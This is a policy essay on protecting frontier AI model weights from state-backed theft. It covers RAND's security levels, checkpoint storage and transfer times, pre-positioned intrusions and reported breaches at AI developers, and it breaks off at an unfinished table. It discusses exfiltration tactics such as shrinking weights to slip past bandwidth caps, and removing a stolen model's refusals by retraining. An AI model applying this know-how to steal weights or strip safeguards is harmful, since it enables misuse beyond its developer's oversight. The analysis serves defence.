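# Securing AI model weights before a dangerous model is trained

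## Weights, security levels and the argument in outline

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, turns text into numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the values it multiplies by. Training starts from near-random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are useful. The developer stores the final weights in a file, and anyone with a copy of that file and suitable hardware can run the model. AI companies therefore guard their weights, and security researchers have begun to ask whether those companies could keep the file from a foreign intelligence service.

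Much of the discussion is about timing, because strong protection needs secure buildings, special hardware and vetted staff, which a company cannot get quickly. Some people who work on the problem therefore argue that a developer must have working protection against state-backed theft before it trains a dangerous model, meaning one whose theft could cause catastrophic harm or shift the balance of power between states. Judging this argument requires a few facts about weights and a scale for ranking attackers.

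### What a thief gets and what a thief still needs

The scale comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation with long ties to national security work. RAND concentrated on weights, rather than on training data or source code, because weights combine every expensive input to a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

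The thief still needs accelerators, the chips built to train and run AI models, and the supply of these chips limits how many copies can run at once. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of the network that the weights fit into. RAND did not consider this much of a barrier. An architecture is a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers have to know. One of them could memorize it, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights.

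A thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and without many of the developer's safeguards. Those safeguards are part of the service around the weights: classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks, logs, and the power to close an account. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest disclosures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has a broader set of blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available only to invited users. Someone who stole the Fable 5 weights would therefore have Mythos 5. A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is in the weights themselves, but a thief can remove it with further training.

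An incident that came to light in April 2026 shows the difference between misusing a service and stealing the weights. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models. One was Mythos Preview, which they could reach for roughly two weeks without its blocking biological classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, because no weights had left the company and the contractors were still using its own service. It could not have cut off access to a copy on someone else's machines. RAND knew of one leak of weights for certain and perhaps a second, each involving a model near the frontier of its day, and cited press reports on Meta's language model in 2023 and on a Mistral model in January 2024.

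The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender somewhat. The weights take up terabytes, and a developer can cap the rate at which data leaves its network. At ten megabits a second, a two-terabyte file takes more than eighteen days to get out, which gives a security team time to notice. Most staff also do not need to read the raw weights and can work through interfaces that return only the model's answers. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so a company that sells access cannot keep its only copy on computers disconnected from the network.

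### The RAND scale

RAND interviewed 32 people: six government national security staff, six security experts from industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, it sorted attack operations into five classes by money, skill, time and existing access. It then defined five security levels, each as the protection needed to keep out one class. An operation in a higher class can do everything that one in a lower class can.

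| Level | Whom the system can probably keep out | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One security specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | A hundred people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million |
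| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 protects against criminals and employees acting on their own, with no government behind the attack. At SL4 the attacker is a state with legal cover, access to communications networks and people who can recruit staff or enter buildings, but the target is one of many. SL5 is meant for a leading state that has decided it must have one particular company's weights and builds tools and teams specifically to get them. Even the most advanced states rarely mount such operations. RAND also worded SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, saying that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most such operations, not that it probably would.

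These definitions don't assign countries to levels. The same intelligence service may run SL4-sized operations against most of its targets and larger ones against a handful. "Secure against China" therefore means little without specifying how badly China wants the weights, and a model that could shift the balance of power is the kind of target on which a state would spend the larger sum.

The security levels draw on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine groups. (An interim version in 2023 had 40, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.) They include exploiting unpatched software, bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, picking up the signals that electronic equipment leaks, and armed break-in. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND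 included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that are not public.

The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only basic defences. A countermeasure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for all three of the weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two state classes. Defences against those eight are part of what separates SL4 and SL5 from SL3. The scores are for one attempt, but states can make several. If a state mounts ten independent operations, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

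The scale is least certain for theft by states. The interviewees largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about the two classes of state attacker. They differed most over side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as power use or stray emissions, and over access to large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet found. RAND suspected that its assessments might be too low, because many national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of never became public. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

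### The argument as premises

Set out in steps, the argument for starting early is this:

1. A thief can take a model's weights once training has begun.
2. Nobody can undo the theft.
3. Protection that would stop a state takes years to put in place.
4. A dangerous model may arrive sooner than that.
5. So the work must start before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

The claim that weights can be stolen during training is empirical and easy to accept. Developers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, and a checkpoint can be stolen like any other file. It is harder to say how much an early checkpoint would be worth to a thief. The claim that theft cannot be undone is also empirical, and the two leaks support it. However, a stolen model becomes outdated as better ones appear, so the harm may shrink over time even if the copy is never recovered.

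The claim about years concerns lead time, the time from deciding on a protection to having it working. Lead time can be measured in principle, but no frontier developer has yet reached the upper security levels, so the evidence has to come from comparable buildings, hardware programmes and vetting systems. There is some evidence that developers think they can't reach the upper levels alone. learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026, quotes RAND as calling robust protection against state-level actors "currently not possible" and adds that such protection will need help from the national security community. If a company must first persuade a government to help, the time spent doing so is part of the lead time.

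The forecast is that a dangerous model may arrive early, and the argument requires only a real chance of this. How large that chance must be depends on the judgement, absent from the numbered premises, that being caught without protection would be much worse than paying for it too soon. A reader can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion because starting early looks too expensive. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that guarding the file would keep the capability from a rival, who might get it by other means.

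If the premises hold, a developer that waits for proof of danger will have a dangerous model before it can protect the weights. For example, if the protection takes three years and the developer orders it on the day a test shows the danger, the developer must either leave the weights exposed for those three years or stop using the model and delete every copy.

RAND concluded in 2024 that if AI systems became rapidly more capable over the next few years, sufficient security would need investment "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. AI systems do seem to have advanced that quickly. For example, ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release after tests pointed to a meaningful leap in its ability to attack computer systems.

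Anthropic has also acted on this reasoning at a lower level of security. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's latest model until then, did not require the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, but that Anthropic had started to put the standard in place because models due soon might require it. The measures, which were not intended to protect against states, were ready when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025.

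### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies spend too little on security for the risks they describe and should have to do more. Mehta (2026), however, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3,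 not at or just below it.

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story independently. Anthropic's objection is partly fair, because an outsider cannot see many of the controls that would lift a company from just under SL3 to just over it. But Anthropic's own disclosures support its critics' view on the bigger question of whether a company can stop a state attacker.

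Those disclosures are in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. Appendix 6.4 covers the security of weights. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days (several unknown flaws exploited in sequence). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping these attackers. Faisal notes that Anthropic is investing heavily to meet it.

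Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that it widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it put the standard into force. Until then, a footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", whereas the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, which would fit a rating of "at or just below".

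The appendix lists ten controls. Anthropic limits the bandwidth of outgoing traffic, requires two people to approve access to weights, and lets only approved programs run. Staff need hardware security keys and authorised devices, and those with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also restricts where in the cloud data may be stored and where privileged commands may come from, divides its network into segments, and monitors it centrally for anomalies. It redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell how complete the controls are. The measures are sensible, and none is a purpose-built site or a new kind of chip. A company can add most of them to rented cloud machines by changing software settings and procedures.

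Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder. Its computing is spreading across more providers, some with less mature security. Model capabilities, and with them the sophistication of attackers, are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company closes legitimate routes to its models' abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly or by obstructing distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. If Anthropic is right, the longer a developer waits to start, the more time it will need to build protection against states.

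## When weights become worth stealing

A developer that wants protection in place before its weights are worth stealing needs to know when that will be. Copies of the weights exist from the first days of a training run. The earliest are close to random numbers and useless, but later copies are worth more, and their value can be high long before the public hears of the model.

### How copies build up during a run

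Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Some developers add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected material such as code and mathematics. Developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

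Developers save checkpoints throughout training because hardware fails. Thousands of accelerator chips pool their results before every update, so one failed chip can halt the whole job. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days it spent pretraining its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from the Korean computing company Lablup. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with a save every half hour, each failure forces developers to repeat an average of 4,096 chip-hours of work, or 15 minutes on each of the 16,384 chips.

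Larger clusters fail more often, so they need more frequent saves. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, uses a rule of thumb of about twenty saves between expected failures. Under its model of failure rates, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators should save every 9.3 minutes and one of 100,000 every 1.5 minutes.

Those are targets, and at least one real run saved much less often. Lablup logged the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 chips in late 2025 (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights). For most of the run, the team saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes. The standard formula for the best interval is √(2δM), where δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. With Lablup's figures of 18 seconds and 56.2 hours, the formula gives 45 minutes, a third of the interval the team used.

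Even at that slower pace, Lablup counted 523 saves in 55 days, each about 1.3 terabytes. Storage use grew by some 510 terabytes over the same period, mostly from checkpoints. That is enough for about 390 complete saves, so the team seems to have kept most of them. Copies may also be stored in several places at once. For example, *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping small records of recent changes in the training machines' memory and sending full checkpoints to remote storage.

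Widely used security standards do not sufficiently cover who may read or alter checkpoint files, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

The later stages add branches because researchers try several recipes on the same starting weights. In a small example, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned versions of a model from before and after mid-training, then tested each at three points during a short stretch of RL. That one comparison produced eight sets of fine-tuned weights.

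Testing a model before release creates more copies of its weights. Outside testers had access to snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4o at different stages of training from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, and the evaluator METR received a GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, gives these dates. Testers can query a snapshot without holding the file, but the developer then has to load the weights onto machines that answer outside requests.

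### How long a copy takes to leave

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A full training checkpoint is much larger because it also holds the optimizer state, a running record used to decide how much to change each weight. Checkpoints commonly add a more precise four-byte copy of each parameter and two four-byte running averages, for a total of 14 bytes per parameter. Including the latest two-byte adjustment brings the total to 16. For a one-trillion-parameter model, MLCommons gives a checkpoint size of 15 terabytes, 13.2 of them optimizer state, although MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists 18 terabytes. Lablup's checkpoints take up just under 13 bytes per parameter.

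The transfer time in seconds is the size in bytes, times eight, divided by the speed in bits per second.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Full training state | 14–16 TB | 31–36 hours | 130–148 days |

At the faster speed, a thief could take the weights overnight. At the slower speed, copying out the full training state would take longer than Meta took to pretrain Llama 3. But a thief can usually do without the optimizer state, which mainly helps the developer resume a run exactly where it stopped. Openly published models normally come as weights alone, and people fine-tune them without trouble. A thief who can run software inside the network could also round each weight to half a byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. That would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes,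 which the thief could copy out in under five days even at 10 megabits per second, so a bandwidth cap would give the defender much less time to notice.

### What an unfinished model is worth

Someone who steals a checkpoint partway through a training run can finish the run themselves. If the whole run takes C operations and the checkpoint comes from a fraction f of the way through, the thief has (1 − f)C operations left to do. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. Suppose a state has 10,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly what NVIDIA's H100 chip manages in large runs. The state would need about 290 days to do a run of 10²⁶ operations from the beginning, but only about 58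 days to finish one from a checkpoint stolen four-fifths of the way through.

The thief would also need suitable data and a recipe for the remaining stages. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty list of motives, that weights reveal a model's architecture and little else about how the developer made it. Banerjee adds that an attacker able to take the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's secrets about how the model was made. That seems right for a state that has spent months inside a company's network.

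Whether the remaining work is worth doing depends on how much of the final ability is already in the checkpoint. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them, and ran RL on puzzles. They could predict how well a model would do after a given amount of RL from its pretraining loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next token. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster once RL began. The same pattern appeared in a language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. For a fixed and fairly small total budget, cutting pretraining short to do more RL did not help.

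Early checkpoints may be more worth stealing than this suggests, because RL can already improve them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to checkpoints from throughout the training of a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. After 4 billion tokens, 8% of the way through, RL raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well as the usual fine-tuning followed by RL on the same checkpoint.

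So a checkpoint from early in a run can have abilities that do not appear until someone trains it further. The model was still weak, however. Some attempts on the earliest checkpoints failed outright, and RL helped less on competition-level problems, which are closer to what a state would want help with. Both experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than a frontier system, so neither can show when the weights become dangerous in a frontier run.

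Researchers disagree about how far later training can take a model beyond its pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) claims that no amount of later training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL can extend reasoning to harder problems than pretraining covered. RL added the most, over 22 percentage points, when the model had seen a limited number of difficult problems in pretraining. On hard chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues likewise found that RL brought out correct moves the fine-tuned model had almost never chosen.

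Training after pretraining makes a large difference to frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not measure what RL adds. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

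A thief who took the weights at the end of pretraining would therefore miss much of what makes a frontier model useful, and would have to add it through further training. Some of the methods are public, including GRPO, an RL method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 and that both Shen's and Bansal's teams used. A competent state laboratory could apply GRPO to stolen weights, though probably with worse training tasks and less experience than the developer has.

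A checkpoint becomes worth stealing once a thief could turn it into something better than the best model available to download for free. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, scored as well on cyber capabilities as closed models had six to seven months earlier. If a developer is near the frontier, its checkpoints probably become worth stealing during pretraining, before anyone has run the tests that would show the finished model to be dangerous.

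The exact point during training when the weights become worth stealing matters little. Meta's pretraining run lasted under two months. If the weights become valuable halfway through a run of that length, the developer has about four more weeks to prepare than if they needed protection from the first checkpoint, and that protection takes years to build. Protecting the whole run is also simpler, since an intruder already present at the start can wait for a better checkpoint.

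### Why protection at release comes too late

A frontier developer usually has its best model for some time before customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal testing and use before a possible release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, at least six weeks before the company announced the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model appeared on 7 April.

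The wait can be longer. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included unreleased internal models from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The November model would therefore have been the more attractive one to steal. Banerjee thinks such models are particularly valuable if they speed up AI research, because a lagging country could use a stolen copy to catch up.

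Model weights are already worth stealing before release, but release exposes them more. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CloakLM* that weights in training change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Once a model is in service, its developer copies fixed weights onto many machines in other companies' data centres and leaves them there for long periods, which gives an attacker more places to look and more time. This is a sound reason to concentrate on the period after release for weights in a chip's memory, which *CloakLM* aims to protect. But saved checkpoints remain after training moves on, as Lablup's filling storage shows.

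OpenAI's highest risk category is "Critical" capability. The company told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), that models which have reached or are forecast to reach this level will need extra security controls during development, whether or not it releases them.

A developer that secures its weights too late cannot fix the mistake by recovering the stolen copy. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes roughly three hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files continued to circulate, and RAND treats the leak as irreversible. The episode is strong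 evidence that a company cannot get leaked weights back. It is weak evidence about how states steal or how much harm follows, because nobody had to break into Meta and LLaMA was not a dangerous model. Meta also knew about the leak within days and could see where people were posting the files, and a company whose weights went to an intelligence service would probably have neither advantage.

Stolen weights can also become more useful over time. In March 2023, the month of the leak, researchers at Stanford turned the smallest LLaMA model into a usable chat assistant for under $600. According to figures relayed by oaoage, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index. Much of that gain presumably came from better training after pretraining, which someone with older pretrained weights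 could try to copy.

Some gains in capability require no further training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stolen checkpoint found harmless in today's tests will stay harmless, because the thief can later use newer methods and more computing power with the same file.

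## Intrusions placed before the valuable model exists

A state that expects a company to train a valuable model has reason to break into the company's network before training starts. Stealing a checkpoint partway through a training run requires access to the network during the run, and a large pretraining run can be over within a few months. RAND's scale allows a year for a standard operation by a leading cyber power and several years for a top-priority one, so a state that started work on the day training began would probably miss the run. It could still go after the finished weights, but it would have lost months, and the developer might have tightened its security by then.

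Security specialists use the term "pre-positioned access" for a hidden foothold set up in advance. Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before defenders find or remove them.

### Why a state gets in early

Breaking in is slow and expensive, but maintaining access costs a state less because an intruder who does almost nothing needs little support and gives defenders little to notice. The state can wait to decide how to use the access until it knows which company has the model it wants.

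A rough calculation shows that breaking into a developer's network early can be worthwhile for a state even if the chance of stealing a valuable model is small. Suppose the state spends $10 million to get in, the top of RAND's range for a standard state operation. The other figures are invented: staying inside costs $1 million a year for three years, and a stolen model is worth $1 billion to the state. The total cost is $13 million, so the expected gain exceeds the cost if there is more than a 1.3% chance that the developer trains such a model within the three years and the state still has access when it does. At that price, a state could afford to break into several developers without knowing which of them will lead.

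States already collect information before they can use it. Faisal reports that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are storing encrypted data now so they can decrypt it when they acquire the means. Soviet intelligence likewise had sources inside the wartime atomic bomb project before a bomb existed.

Besides costing money, breaking in early gives the defenders more time to find the intruder. Discovery exposes methods that the state may be using elsewhere, and it usually prompts the victim to rebuild its defences. A state with only one or two ways into a well-defended company may prefer to save them until it knows the target is valuable enough. This probably means fewer early footholds in the best-defended companies, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

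### Long intrusions outside AI

The clearest official account of access held in reserve concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and their partners confirmed that the group had broken into the networks of several critical infrastructure organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some of those networks, the agencies saw signs that the group had had access for at least five years. That means it had got in by about the start of 2019, some four years before the agencies first publicised its activity in May 2023.

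The intruders did little with this access. They studied the networks, stole login details and then mostly went quiet, returning to keep their logins current. Industry investigators did not see them remove any data. In one network they probably copied the store of account credentials from three servers over four years, and in another they copied it twice in nine months. The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis, because neither its targets nor its behaviour fitted ordinary spying.

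Volt Typhoon is an imperfect guide to weight theft because its aim was apparently sabotage and some of its victims were small organisations with limited security. But the case shows that a state will spend resources to hold access for years without using it. It also exposes a weakness in a defence that AI developers rely on, which is to cap outgoing traffic. A cap slows a thief who is copying weights, and may reveal one, but it cannot reveal an intruder who is sending almost nothing out.

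Salt Typhoon, a second group that the United States links to China, sought information. The FBI and CISA announced in November 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied data connected with court-ordered surveillance. In August 2025, US and allied agencies traced activity overlapping with Salt Typhoon's back to at least 2021. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved, found that the group had kept its access to one network for more than three years. An intruder who keeps access to a telephone network doesn't need to know in advance whose calls will matter, because the access will already be in place if someone becomes a candidate or an official two years later.

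The SolarWinds compromise began at a supplier, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They were inside the company by September 2019, and from early 2020 they hid a backdoor in genuine Orion updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. Nobody noticed until December 2020, about fifteen months after the first known entry, when the security firm FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, then the White House official leading the response, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had gone on to exploit, or roughly 0.6% of the customers who had installed the backdoor. The intruders had first gained possible access to thousands of organisations, then chosen among them.

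Most intruders do not last nearly as long. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the median dwell time in the intrusions it investigated in 2024 at 11 days. But many of those were extortion cases, in which the attackers announce themselves to get paid. Any such figure also leaves out intruders nobody has found. The long cases show what a capable state can do when it wants to stay, but not how a state's attempt on a well-defended company typically turns out.

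### What has happened at AI developers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, attributes this account to two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. But researchers' discussions could help someone who later steals a checkpoint finish training it.

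OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. It did not alert the FBI, and nobody thought the hacker was working for a foreign government, according to Fortune (2024). The breach is therefore evidence about how well OpenAI guarded its internal discussions at the time, and only indirectly about the threat from states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff, took it as a warning and wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries.

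The next year, a suspected state-linked group tried to breach OpenAI and failed. The company disclosed in October 2024 that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent OpenAI staff support requests with malicious attachments. If anyone had opened them, the group could have taken screenshots and copied data. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's filters stopped the messages before they reached staff inboxes. OpenAI's defences worked in this case, but the method of attack was fairly ordinary.

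Microsoft, which develops its own models and runs data centres for other developers, did less well against a more capable opponent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the reported breaches at leading AI companies. The best-documented intrusion into those systems began in late November 2023. Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks later, and blamed the same Russian service that had exploited SolarWinds. The intruders read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. In March 2024 Microsoft added that they had used what they found there to reach some of its source code and internal systems. They did so even after the company knew about them and was trying to remove them. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that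 they took model weights.

Intruders can also gain access through a supplier. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's running Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The article describes this as probably the most significant of several recent incidents at Anthropic. The date matters because existing access can carry over to each new model as soon as the company connects that model to the same systems.

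Some people get access through their jobs. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI employee charged with planting a recording device was affiliated with the Saudi government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

Former US officials think foreign intelligence services are interested in AI developers. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, argued that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models, since governments no longer hold all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said US counterintelligence had fallen behind because the focus on terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers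 in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies are now among the targets.

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), which covered the hearing, also reported that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum research. The testimony is informed opinion about what China wants. In Defense One's account, no witness described a specific intrusion at an AI developer, so the hearing adds little to what outsiders know about whether anyone has broken into one.

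### No confirmed theft of weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is not really an exception, because Meta had already given the files to outside researchers. No confirmed theft seems to have come to light in the year since the report's December 2025 cutoff. The Financial Times story of December 2026 about weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic concerned what a state could do, and Faisal's account of it mentions no past theft.

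The lack of publicly known thefts is more reassuring the more likely a theft would be to become public. Let p be the chance, judged before considering this lack of reports, that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and let d be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If no theft has become public, the chance that one has happened is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30%. The chance then falls to about 8% if d is 80%, but only to about 28% if d is 10%.

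There are several reasons to think d is low for a state. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. An intelligence service has no reason to post what it took or demand a ransom. The developer would have to notice the copying, work out what was taken and then decide to announce it. A company may not take that last step, as OpenAI's forum breach shows. The public learned of that breach from a newspaper more than a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that AI developers lack access to the classified threat intelligence that might help them know what to look for.

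Even large technology companies miss capable intruders. In 2023, a group linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations. The US State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

However, some companies do find state intruders and disclose them. FireEye went public within days of tracing its breach to SolarWinds, and Microsoft announced its email intrusion a week after detecting it. Weights are also large files that developers watch more closely than email. The White House and US developers have accused several Chinese firms of covertly distilling American models, which is weak evidence against widespread theft because a firm that already had the weights would have less reason to do this. But an intelligence service that had stolen a model might not share it with commercial firms.

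The lack of publicly reported thefts is decent evidence that criminals have not been stealing and selling frontier weights, because a sale would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence that states have not stolen them. It is weakest as evidence against pre-positioned access, because an intruder who is waiting for a better model has not stolen anything yet. A state could have entered an AI developer's network in 2024 and kept its access for later use, as Volt Typhoon did with other networks, without committing a theft that anyone could discover.

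### Closing the door on an intruder already inside

A small calculation with invented rates shows how much this matters for a developer that tightens its security at the last moment. No one has published real rates for AI developers.

Suppose that when a developer's network has no state intruder in it, one gets in at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once every five years on average. The developer then evicts the intruder at a rate of 0.5 a year, for an average dwell time of two years. Over a long period, entries and evictions must balance. If q is the share of time with an intruder inside, then 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5q, which gives q = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

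Now suppose the developer closes every way in on the day training starts but looks for intruders no harder than before. The chance that an intruder is still inside after t years is 29% × e^(−0.5t). That chance is still about 25% after three months and 17% after a year, and it takes nearly seven years to fall to 1%.

The chance that an intruder is inside at some point during the first year of training is a better measure of the danger than the chance that one is inside a year later. A thief can copy two terabytes in a few hours on a fast connection, so an intruder whom the developer evicts after six months may have had plenty of time to copy the weights.

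| What the developer does | Chance of an intruder inside at some point in the first year |
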